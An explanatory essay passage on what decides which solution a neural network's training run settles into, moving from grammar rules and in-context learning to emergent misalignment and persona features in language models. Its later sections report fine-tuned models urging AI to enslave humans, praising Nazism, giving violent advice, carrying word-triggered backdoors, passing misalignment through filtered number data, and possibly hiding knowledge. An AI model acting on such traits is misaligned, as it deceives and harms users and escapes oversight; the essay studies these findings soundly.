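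The maps of all four models developed in very similar ways, though not identically. For example, the beginnings of words, numbers and repeated phrases tended to occupy the same regions in each. The maps show how the models' parts respond to broad categories of text, but they don't show which word a model will predict. Their similarity is therefore compatible with the finding by Fehlauer and colleagues that models with different seeds can disagree considerably on individual words.

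### Reordered neurons and separate basins

Some differences between networks are superficial. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer doesn't change what the network computes, as long as each neuron keeps its connections. This is called *permutation symmetry*, and it gives a layer of ten neurons 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent orderings.

The two-neuron network from the first section and its swapped copy compute the same function, but there is a barrier between them because their neurons are in a different order. Swapping the neurons back removes the barrier.

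Two networks are *linearly mode connected* if there is no loss barrier on the straight line between their parameters. A barrier found without first matching the networks' neurons is poor evidence that they have learned different things. Transformers may also differ by more than the order of their neurons. Two cores that carry the same information can lie in different directions, and Schiffman suggests that this helps explain why averaging the weights of separately trained models often works badly.

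Barriers can also reflect real differences in behaviour. For example, Juneja and colleagues found two basins among McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models, and only the models in one basin made some use of sentence structure. All the models started from the same pretrained BERT, so their neurons probably stayed in roughly the same order, and reordering alone is unlikely to explain the barrier. Knowing which basin one of these models was in helped predict how it would handle misleading sentences.

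However, differences between basins don't always match differences in behaviour. The two swapped networks behave identically even though a barrier separates them. In the two-weight model, perfect fits in the same basin behave differently. Forecasting from basins therefore requires checking, for each kind of network and task, whether they match differences in behaviour.

### Do all good models come to represent the world alike?

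Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader kind of sameness in their 2024 paper, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that networks represent their inputs more and more alike as the networks become larger and more capable, even if they have different architectures and learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. They suggest that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

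A *representation* is the list of internal values that a network produces for an input. To compare two networks, researchers give both the same inputs and check whether inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other. Global measures, such as *CKA* (centred kernel alignment), compare the similarities between all pairs of inputs, while local measures compare only each input's nearest neighbours.

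Two networks can give each input the same nearest neighbour but differ in the relative distances between inputs. Suppose one network places three inputs at 0, 1 and 10 on a line, and another places them at 0, 4 and 9. Each input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but the right gap is nine times as large as the left in the first network, while the two gaps are nearly equal in the second.

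*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) found that part of the reported convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Models can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger or have more layers. If researchers compare two 30-layer models and report the best match between any two layers, they choose from 900 scores, and some will be high by chance. Gröger and colleagues paired the inputs at random to estimate how high the scores would be by chance.

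*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that this correction largely removed the trend towards greater similarity in larger models for CKA and other global measures, but the trend remained for nearest neighbours. Larger models are therefore more similar in which inputs they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. The paper also cautions that the measures differ in more than scale, since some compare distances and others only the order of neighbours.

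A shared architecture can also produce similarity without learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models but 0.864 between models with random weights, so training had made them less alike. The similarity between trained models was mostly in the layers that process the input, before the layers that produce the answer, and it was strongest on hard problems where the models' reasoning failed. Two models can therefore represent a question similarly and still handle it differently.

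Conversely, models can represent inputs differently and still behave identically. Suppose a network represents each input with two internal numbers, and three inputs have the values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the first input's nearest neighbour is the second. If we multiply the first number by ten for every input and divide the weights applied to it by ten, the network's outputs stay the same, but the first input's nearest neighbour is now the third.

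This freedom may explain why training affects some kinds of similarity more than others. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the training procedure and the objective determine which similarities hold reliably across runs. In a linear *autoencoder*, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it, the reconstruction step can undo any invertible change to the internal values. The paper proves that the training procedure determines which of these changes the network ends up with, and therefore whether distances agree between runs.

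*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even real convergence wouldn't show that the models have found a single underlying reality, and that some of the measured agreement may be spurious correlation. The paper suggests judging representations by the tasks they serve. This seems right for forecasting behaviour, whether or not there is a single underlying reality, because a representation affects behaviour only through how the rest of the network uses it.

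### The sameness that matters for prediction

For forecasting, two runs are the same if we can use what we learn from one to predict how the other will behave on the inputs we care about. They need to respond in the same way when the input changes and fail in the same cases, but their weights, coordinates and neighbours can differ.

How much we need to know about a network's internals depends on what we want to predict. To predict the answers of an undamaged network that adds modulo 59, it's enough to know that it has learned the task. To predict what happens when only one circle remains, we also need to know how the network combines its inputs. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, the Pizza network's accuracy then dropped to zero for certain values of a − b, while the Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. McCracken and colleagues' general account covers both networks, so it can't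 be used to predict which pattern of errors will occur.

The most useful types would therefore be as broad as possible without hiding differences of this kind. The types Li and colleagues identified among models that track shuffled objects come close, since a model's type helped predict its errors on longer sequences even though the internal layout varied within a type. Schiffman's grammar experiment is also encouraging. He found the direction using only "is", "are", "was" and "were", yet reversing it disrupted agreement with other verbs in freely generated text. However, the experiment tested the effect of changing a model internally, and two models that respond alike to such a change could still treat an unfamiliar sentence differently.

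## What decides which kind of solution a run ends in?

Small changes to the starting weights could switch nearly all the sorting networks from one solution type to the other. Training data, training length and network size also affect the outcome. Grammar suits experiments on the effect of training data because two rules can agree on every training sentence but differ on others.

### Two rules for forming a question

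The task, which Zhao and colleagues used, is to turn a statement into a question. The *linear rule* moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the *hierarchical rule*, which is correct in English, moves the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

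In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers only on questions for which the two rules agree, then tested them on sentences for which the rules differ. A score of 100% again means that a model always follows the hierarchical rule, and 0% that it always follows the linear one.

The sentence about the unicorn who doesn't sing is *centre-embedded*, meaning that a clause stands between the subject and its verb. In a *right-branching* sentence, such as the one about the dogs, the extra clause comes at the end. The training questions couldn't include centre-embedded sentences, because these would have revealed which rule was right. But the training data can include a second task, in which the network repeats a statement, and those statements can be centre-embedded.

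These repeated statements determined which rule the networks learned. None of the 50 seeds led to the hierarchical rule when there were no statements or only right-branching ones. The networks strongly favoured that rule when all the statements were centre-embedded. The training questions were the same each time, and every network got 100% on new questions of the kind seen in training.

Qin and colleagues explain this with an argument from linguistics. Their networks learn by predicting each next word. In a right-branching sentence, the words just before a verb are usually enough to predict its form. But in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here", the noun nearest the verb is "cabinet", and "are" has to agree with "keys". To predict sentences like this well, a network has to track which verb belongs to which subject, and the hierarchical rule for questions needs the same information.

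A second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, gave a similar result. In "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the verb should become "smiles", but a network that looks only at the nearest noun writes "smile". When 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most seeds did worse than chance on right-branching test sentences like this one. As the share rose to 50%, most seeds came to handle both kinds correctly, although the total number of training sentences stayed the same.

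### Mixed data and seeds that disagree

For the question task, Qin and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of statement in five different proportions and trained networks from 50 random seeds on each mixture. They tested each network every 2,000 steps and measured its instability as the average size of the change in its score between consecutive tests. A score that alternates between 30% and 70% has an instability of 40 points, while one that climbs steadily from 0% to 100% over 150 tests has an instability of 0.67 points.

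Every stable run ended at either 0% or 100%, whatever the mixture. When 10% of the statements were right-branching and the rest centre-embedded, some stable runs ended at each extreme. The unstable runs swung back and forth throughout training and often finished in between, so the two clusters are clear only without them. Training loss and accuracy on familiar questions stayed steady and were nearly the same for every seed.

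A run could in principle hold steady at 60%, so it isn't true by definition that stable runs follow one rule. Stable runs without a general rule did appear when the statements were less varied. Qin and colleagues measured variety by the number of different sentence structures, and used only centre-embedded statements:

| Different structures | What the networks did |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable, but applied the hierarchical rule only to structures seen in training |
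| 5 to 20 | Unstable |
| 50 or more | Stable, and followed the hierarchical rule in general |

The same three stages appeared when 99% of the statements were right-branching, except that the most varied data then led to the linear rule. So the variety of the data affects whether a network adopts a general rule, and the balance of sentence types affects which one.

### Do transformers prefer linear rules?

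Earlier studies gave conflicting answers. Petty and Frank (2021) and Mueller and colleagues (2022) found that transformers trained from scratch on ambiguous data followed linear rules. Murty and colleagues (2023) found that transformers came to follow the hierarchical rule if training continued long after they had fitted the training data perfectly.

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, pointed out that these studies also differed in their training objective. Murty and colleagues had trained their networks to predict every token in a sequence, while the earlier studies scored only the output. In the example about the dogs, the first objective scores all 21 tokens, including punctuation and a task marker, while the second scores only the 10 in the question. Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on five tasks, and only the objective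 of predicting every token led consistently to strong hierarchical generalisation.

This fits well with the result on centre embedding. A network can repeat a statement it has just read without having learned any grammar, but it needs grammar to predict the next verb form while reading the statement. If only the output counts towards the loss, the network probably learns much less from centre-embedded statements.

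Ahuja and colleagues also found that one network can contain both rules. By removing different attention heads, they uncovered one subnetwork that followed the linear rule and another that followed the hierarchical rule. Both persisted during training, even when the whole network's answers mostly followed one rule. When they added examples that only the hierarchical rule could explain, the competing subnetworks disappeared.

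To explain why transformers usually learn the hierarchical rule, they wrote hierarchical and linear grammars for their datasets and scored each on how well it fitted the data and how simple it was. Transformers tended to generalise hierarchically when a hierarchical grammar had the better combined score. In one case a linear grammar scored better, and the transformers failed to generalise hierarchically. So we need not assume that transformers have a fixed bias towards either rule. But this is a correlation across a few artificial datasets, and the scores don't explain why runs with different seeds generalise differently after training on the same data.

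### Memorising tasks or learning to solve new ones

In the grammar experiments, both rules fit the training questions perfectly. When solutions instead differ slightly in loss, the length of training can also affect which one a run ends in. The best-studied example is *in-context learning*, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

Suppose each task is to multiply by a hidden number, the slope, and the prompt shows some inputs with slightly noisy outputs. Suppose also that training used only the slopes 1 and 3. A *memorising* strategy stores these two slopes, checks how well each fits the examples in the prompt, and averages them with most of the weight on the better one. A *generalising* strategy estimates the slope from the examples alone, pulling its estimate slightly towards zero to allow for noise. After seeing the outputs for inputs 1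 and 2, the two strategies predict these outputs for input 4:

| Hidden slope | Right answer | Memorising | Generalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (used in training) | 12 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| 2.5 (new) | 10 | 12.0 | 9.5 |

The memorising strategy does better on training tasks and worse on new ones. Since the loss depends only on training tasks, one might expect long training to always end in memorising.

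*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested this with tasks defined by eight hidden numbers instead of one. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising strategy and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards the generalising strategy, even though this made it somewhat less accurate on the training tasks.

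Training on more examples brought the transformer closer to memorising when the number of tasks was below a threshold, and closer to generalising when it was above. The threshold was between about 16,000 and 33,000 tasks, or between about 2,000 and 4,000 in a smaller transformer. Adding or widening layers raised the threshold, so a network with more capacity needs more varied data before it stops memorising. Weight decay lowered the threshold.

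Below the threshold, the smaller transformers first approached the generalising strategy and then moved away from it. With up to about 1,000 tasks, the training time before this turn grew as about M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks nearly doubled the time. Above the threshold, Raventós and colleagues saw no such turn, even in runs four times as long.

### Why a strategy can appear and later fade

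A task with more than two strategies shows this rise and fall in more detail. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on sequences generated by between 4 and 2,048 different Markov chains with ten states each. Their transformers used four strategies:

| | Counts single states | Counts pairs of neighbouring states |
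|---|---|---|
| **Compares the prompt with stored chains** | Crude memorising | Precise memorising |
| **Uses only the prompt** | Crude generalising | Precise generalising |

The transformers memorised when trained on few chains and generalised when trained on many. With numbers in between, they often began by memorising, switched to generalising and then slowly returned to memorising. With 128 chains, for example, errors on both training and new chains dropped at around step 600, but later only errors on new chains rose again. Park and colleagues' explanation is that precise memorising gives a lower loss on the training chains but takes longer to develop.

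Capacity mattered here too. A transformer four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before precise generalising appeared. With two states instead of ten, the chains were so easy to store that even 2,048 of them almost never led to precise generalising.

They also described each partly trained network as a weighted mixture of the four strategies, choosing the weights to match its outputs on training chains. The same mixture weights predicted how its errors on new chains would rise and fall over training. Here, knowing the solution types did make behaviour on unfamiliar inputs predictable. But each set of mixture weights came from a network that already existed, so the method couldn't forecast the mixture.

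### Weighing loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed a formula for the mixture itself. They treat the network's prediction as a weighted average of a memorising prediction M and a generalising prediction G:

prediction = p·M + (1 − p)·G, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−η)).

The number η is the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising. If η is 0, both strategies have equal weight. In Bayesian reasoning, these log odds are the sum of the evidence from the data and the preference that existed before any data, so the formula has two terms:

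η = γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − ln 2·(K_M^β − K_G^β).

The first term is the evidence. ΔL is how much lower memorising's average loss is on training sequences, and N is the number of training steps. An ideal learner would gain evidence in proportion to N, but real networks learn less efficiently. Their loss typically approaches a floor, and the excess above that floor shrinks like 1/n^α at step n. The sum of this excess over N steps grows roughly like N^(1−α), which Wurgaft and colleagues use as the effective amount of data. If α is 0.5, four times as much training provides only twice the evidence.

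The second term penalises complexity. K_M and K_G are the description lengths of the two strategies, and a strategy's starting probability is proportional to 2^(−K^β). To estimate K, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each strategy as a short program, compressed the program and any stored data with four standard tools, and took the smallest result. The memorising program has to store every training task, so its K grows with the number of tasks.

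Suppose γ = 1, α = 0.5 and ΔL = 0.05. The weight on memorising then changes like this for two sizes of penalty:

| Training steps | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| 40,000 | 50% | under 0.01% |
| 90,000 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 160,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

Early in training there is little evidence, so the simpler generalising strategy dominates. The evidence keeps growing while the penalty stays the same, so memorising eventually takes over. Doubling the penalty makes the switch take four times as long. More tasks can also shrink ΔL, because memorising enough tasks covers the possibilities almost as well as a general method. If the penalty doubles and ΔL halves, the switch comes after 640,000 steps. As ΔL approaches zero, the predicted time approaches infinity, and the network keeps generalising however long training lasts.

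The trade-off resembles the free energy from singular learning theory, but here the evidence grows more slowly with training and the penalty is fixed. The practical advantage is that Wurgaft and colleagues can estimate a strategy's complexity before any network has learned it.

### How well the formula fits, and what it assumes

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, classification, and predicting the next ball drawn from an urn. For each set-up, they trained networks on 4 to 4,096 tasks and fitted only α, β and γ, using 80% of the combinations of training length and number of tasks. The formula predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly, both for these combinations and for the 20% held back. Across 72 comparisons with different network widths, prompt lengths and task sizes, it explained on average 97% of the variation in regression outputs. The average rank correlation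 for the urn task was 0.97, and the average agreement in classification was 0.92.

The formula doesn't use the network's weights and needs only three numbers for a whole set of runs, whereas fitting a separate mixture at every point, as Park and colleagues did, could take more than 900. However, the held-back points lie among the points used for fitting, so predicting them mostly tests how well the formula fills gaps. A harder test was to predict how long networks take to switch to memorising in much longer runs, with up to 512 tasks and 10 million steps. As predicted, the time grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks, but the last two switches came later than predicted.

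Several things had to be in place before the formula could work:

- **The candidate strategies.** Wurgaft and colleagues knew how they had generated the tasks, so they could write down the best memorising and generalising predictions. The formula weighs strategies but doesn't find them.
- **A starting point.** An untrained network has learned neither strategy, so they applied the formula only once a blend of the two could describe the network's outputs. They chose the cut-off by judgement.
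- **A measure of complexity.** A short program isn't necessarily easy for a transformer to carry out. The exponent β partly corrects for this, but it comes from fitting trained networks.
- **A constant γ.** In the derivation, γ depends on a strategy's average loss, which varies with the strategy and the number of tasks. The fit nevertheless uses a single value.

The theory also accounts for capacity through the exponent β. It fell as the networks' hidden layers became wider, which shrinks the penalty and makes memorising more likely. This agrees with the results on wider networks from Raventós and colleagues and from Park and colleagues. But because β has to be fitted, the theory can't be used to predict how much a wider network will memorise.

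The fits use prompts from the training tasks, which is their most important limit for forecasting. Wurgaft and colleagues leave new tasks to future work, although the two strategies differ most on those. Each fit also combines runs trained on different numbers of tasks, so a good fit doesn't show that two seeds trained on the same number would reach the same strategy. In the grammar experiments, a balance between two rules often meant that some seeds followed one rule and some the other. A formula for the average balance couldn't be used to predict which rule a given seed would follow.

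The formula also conflicts with the threshold that Raventós and colleagues reported, since it implies that networks keep shifting towards memorising as long as memorising has any advantage in loss. On the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues did see networks move slowly towards memorising even with many tasks. Raventós and colleagues argue that their results reflect a real difference in how training proceeds, because the scaling of the turning point stopped holding near the threshold. Runs of limited length can't easily distinguish a switch that never happens from one that happens very late, so the two theories may predict the same result for someone who has to stop training at a given point.

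### How early is the outcome settled?

In principle, the starting weights, the data order and the settings together determine how a training run ends. Forecasting requires predicting that outcome without completing the run. The starting weights alone may not be enough, since some of the networks that tracked shuffled objects diverged when only the data order changed.

The clearest theory of how early differences grow concerns single neurons. In *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, Pinson (2026) studied two-class classifiers with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Early in training, each neuron's weights turn towards a target direction that depends on which examples activate the neuron. Many neurons share the same few targets. The closer a neuron is to its target, the faster its weights grow.

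Suppose two neurons with weights of equal size start 10° and 60° from the same target, and their weights grow exponentially at rates of cos 10° ≈ 0.98 and cos 60° = 0.5. If the angles stayed fixed, the first neuron's weights would be about 127 times as large as the second's after 10 units of time. Both neurons keep turning, but the one that reaches the target direction first has a head start in exponential growth. Its growth reduces the error, which leaves less for the other neuron to learn from.

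In a network trained on CIFAR-10 pictures, a neuron's starting angle largely predicted the final size of its weights. Pinson uses this to explain *lottery tickets*, small parts of a network that can be trained alone, from their starting weights, to about the same accuracy as the whole network. The race explains why some neurons matter more than others in the finished network. It applies to networks that learn features, in the rich regime, and would have much less effect in the lazy regime.

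But knowing which neurons will dominate isn't enough to predict the solution type. If neuron 12 dominates in one run and neuron 40 in another, both may end up pointing in the same direction, and the two networks could compute the same function. The starting angles would help predict the type only if they also affected which targets attract any neurons at all. The sorting results suggest that something like this can happen between layers, since a slightly larger starting scale in one layer changed the method the network learned.

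Early behaviour is an unreliable guide as well. A transformer that generalises after 1,000 steps may memorise later, and one that follows the linear rule may adopt the hierarchical one long after fitting its training data. For in-context learning, the number of tasks and the length of training help predict when a change will occur. Prediction is harder in the grammar experiments, because training loss and accuracy on familiar questions look the same whichever rule the model ends up following. Scores on unfamiliar sentences distinguish the rules, but they keep changing in unstable runs. Qin and colleagues measured stability over the whole of training, so their measure cannot show which runs had reliable early scores until those runs have finished.

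## Does fine-tuning move language models into a few behavioural types?

In the grammar and in-context learning experiments, researchers knew the candidate solutions and could check which one a network followed. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, but something like solution types may appear during *fine-tuning*, the further training of a trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. After fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad answer, some models give harmful answers on many unrelated subjects, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. One explanation is that training moves the model towards a different *persona*, a consistent character with its own traits, instead of changing only how it answers that kind of question. If a model can express only a few personas, knowing them might help predict the effects of fine-tuning.

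### Insecure code and its controls

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment or warning. The requests didn't mention security. On new coding requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

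Its answers also changed on subjects unrelated to code. On eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The misaligned answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology, and violent advice. A language model graded the answers for harm, and the researchers filtered out incoherent ones.

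They also fine-tuned models on three control datasets:

| Fine-tuning data | Behaviour on other subjects |
|---|---|
| Insecure code without comment | Broad misalignment |
| Secure code | No similar misalignment |
| The same insecure code, explicitly requested by the user | No similar misalignment |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | Complies with harmful requests, but no similar misalignment |

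The third dataset contains the same flawed code as the first, so the code alone cannot explain the difference. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, since giving someone flawed code looks malicious only when they didn't ask for it. The last control shows that harmful fine-tuning can have more than one result. The insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests, while the models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly malicious.

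The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and reached about 50% in GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues report that Turner, Soligo and colleagues got rates of up to 40% by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations. Their models had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and the rate rose with size in every model family except Gemma.

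### How consistent is the new behaviour?

The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the same questions only 20% of the time, so it was not reliably malicious. Its behaviour also depended on the form of the question. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers as Python code, the rate of misaligned answers rose in all the insecure-code models, including some that had seemed unaffected.

The same thing happened with training data that contained only numbers. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue nearly 15,000 number sequences, and then removed the instruction from the data. The continuations often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Models fine-tuned on these sequences gave the most misaligned answers when the wording around a question resembled the training prompts. In another experiment, fine-tuned models behaved badly only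 when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a certain word, so a test without the trigger would miss the problem.

The researchers also tracked the change during training, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct with five random seeds. After about 40 steps, the models trained on insecure code began to diverge from those trained on secure code in their probability of choosing misaligned answers, which then rose steadily in the insecure-code models. The two groups had begun to differ on the coding task slightly earlier, but performance on it kept improving afterwards, so stopping early would not have kept the coding habit while avoiding the misaligned answers. The steady rise looks more like a gradual shift in a mixture of solution types than a jump from one type to another.

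### Why a general change may be easier than a narrow one

The two-weight model from the first section shows how training on one subject could affect others. Suppose a language model's tendency to give bad advice changes by w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The input x₁ stands for a general "bad character" feature the language model already has and equals 4 for every question. The input x₂ equals 1 for medical questions and 0 for other questions. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice then means training on the single point (4, 1), with a target of, say, 1.

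Starting from no change, gradient descent reaches the nearest perfect fit, which is (4/17, 1/17). On a car question, with inputs (4, 0), the tendency rises by 16/17, or 94% of its rise on medical questions. The weights (0, 1) also fit the training data perfectly and don't change the tendency on the car question, but they are about four times as far from the starting point. Gradient descent would reach this narrow solution if the training data also included good advice about cars, represented by the point (4, 0) with target 0.

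The result depends on the general feature already being strong. Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the two solutions in real models by training both. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice produced the general one. To get the narrow one, they had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. The general solution was more efficient (it reached a lower loss for a given size of weight change) and more stable (noise in the weights raised its loss less). We would expect the greater efficiency from the two-weight model, while the greater stability is closer to the arguments about flat minima.

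*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same effect with a much weaker training signal. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns from complete answers, which could carry many subtle signs of a bad character. Wang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores each of the model's own answers, and rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers. The model still became broadly misaligned in several of the domains they tried. They conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

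Damage to earlier safety training, a rival explanation suggested by the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), cannot fully account for the emergent misalignment that narrow fine-tuning causes. Models that never had such training also become misaligned. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the standard version. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text. That result is harder to interpret because the model answered every question with code, which makes insecure code hard to distinguish from a malicious answer.

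### Persona features inside GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues also looked for a general feature of this kind inside GPT-4o. They first fine-tuned it on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with three random seeds for each dataset. All the wrong-answer datasets caused a similar degree of misalignment, though subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than absurd ones.

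Wang and colleagues compared the models before and after fine-tuning using a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's internal values down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a direction in the space of internal values, and *steering* a model means adding a multiple of this direction to these values while the model writes. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, steered GPT-4o with each, and selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding any of these ten made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

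The researchers call the most effective one the "toxic persona" feature. It was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined, and in ordinary text it responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. They trained the autoencoder on the model's pretraining data, so the feature appears to come from pretraining rather than from the bad advice. Some of the reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers also mentioned characters such as a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

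OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that fine-tuning also weakened other features. The feature that weakened most is normally strongest at the start of each assistant reply. Adding it back reduced misaligned answers to below 1% in all the misaligned models. But subtracting features of this kind from the original model often had little effect, so losing the helpful character doesn't by itself make a model malicious.

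These experiments show that the features affect behaviour, but not how many types of behaviour fine-tuning produces. Wang and colleagues selected the ten features because they control misalignment, and a single feature can be active to any degree. Three seeds per dataset are also too few to rule out a second type. Fine-tuning on only 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

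### Is the assistant a character?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a broader theory, which draws on earlier work by many others. In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict text, much of it written by people or describing what they do. To predict a character's next words, the model needs some representation of the character's beliefs and aims. In *post-training*, developers turn the model into an assistant. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, argue that post-training mainly refines one of the characters the model can already simulate, which they call the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence of what the Assistant is like.

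Suppose the odds are initially 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant is honest rather than malicious, and a malicious programmer is 20 times as likely as an honest one to slip a flaw into someone's code. Three such examples multiply the odds of malice by 20³ = 8,000, so the odds become 8 to 1 that the Assistant is malicious. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would provide it, and the odds would not change. This fits the control experiment with requested code. Developers can use the same idea to prevent emergent misalignment by rewriting training prompts to include a request for the undesired behaviour, a technique called *inoculation prompting*.

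The same calculation raises a difficulty if we add a third character, who always writes insecure code but is otherwise kind. Suppose this character starts out very unlikely but makes each training example 1% more probable than the malicious character does. Over 6,000 examples, its odds relative to the malicious character grow by a factor of about 10²⁶, so a learner that simply weighed evidence would learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general. It could end up with the malicious character only if that character fit the data practically as well, or if training stopped before such small differences mattered. Marks and colleagues themselves consider it somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as only updating on evidence.

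They also give a reason that doesn't depend on exact Bayesian reasoning. Deep learning probably has an inductive bias towards reusing a model's existing mechanisms, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. Simulated characters can already pursue goals flexibly in conversation, so adapting one is easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. In the two-weight model, the large first input similarly makes the existing feature easier to use.

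### Objections to the persona account

Some behaviour of language models doesn't resemble that of any character. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and researchers can construct near-gibberish strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the model's limited abilities or to "bugs" that distort its portrayal of the Assistant. They may be right, but the theory is hard to test if human-like behaviour supports it and other behaviour counts as a faulty portrayal. Testing it requires a way to identify in advance which failures are bugs.

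Post-training also affects text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless probability problem and a request to help poison a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message with the result of the flip. It gave the harmless task's side a probability of 88% and the other side 1%. Across variants of the test, the model's pretrained version typically gave each side about 50%. The Assistant's preferences may have affected how the model writes other characters, or the model may have preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues don't think this kind of evidence settles which explanation is right.

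*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports another difficult case. The researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on the insecure-code dataset, then had it generate number sequences. They removed sequences containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned. It's hard to see how anyone could infer the writer's character from the remaining numbers, so asking what sort of person would write the training data wouldn't have predicted this result.

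Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on how much the persona account leaves out. At one end, the model has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs simulated characters and has no goals. In between, post-training could create a "router", a simple mechanism that chooses which character to simulate. For example, if developers train a model to answer questions about recent events but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to simulate a character who lies about the Olympics, or it could switch to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, someone who understood only the Assistant's personality would not predict that the system as a whole hides what it knows, even though no character lies.

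### How many dimensions do personas have?

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to map a model's characters directly. They instructed three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 roles ranging from *editor* and *consultant* to *ghost* and *hive*. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, giving 1,200 answers. They averaged the model's internal values over the answers to get a point for each role. If a model sometimes played a role fully and sometimes still identified itself as an AI, the role could have two points.

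Lu and colleagues then used *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, were enough to account for 70% of the variation between roles. To see whether the same directions recurred across models, they compared how the roles lined up along each one:

| Direction | Correlation between Qwen and Llama | Correlation of Gemma with the other two |
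|---|---|---|
| First | Above 0.92 | Above 0.92 |
| Second | 0.89 | Below 0.61 |
| Third | 0.56 | Close to zero |

The first direction runs from fantastical characters such as *bard* and *ghost* to roles such as *reviewer* and *consultant*. The models' default behaviour lies almost at the *reviewer* and *consultant* end of this direction, but nearer the middle of the other main directions. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an *Assistant Axis*, which points from the average role to the default Assistant. The directions were nearly identical in Gemma's base model when it processed the same answers, which suggests that they exist before post-training.

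So one direction recurs clearly across model families, and the rest recur less and less. Steering along the shared direction still produces different characters in different models. When Lu and colleagues steered along it, away from the Assistant, Qwen often claimed a human life history, Gemma preferred nonhuman identities, and Llama's answers were split evenly between the two. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma both shifted to mystical, poetic prose.

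Behaviour can also vary along a few dimensions without falling into a few types, just as people's heights vary along one dimension without forming groups. Even if each direction had only three settings (low, middle and high), 4 directions would allow 81 combinations, and 19 would allow more than a billion. The analysis also starts from averages over many answers, which removes the variation within each role. In ordinary chats, the persona directions accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' internal values.

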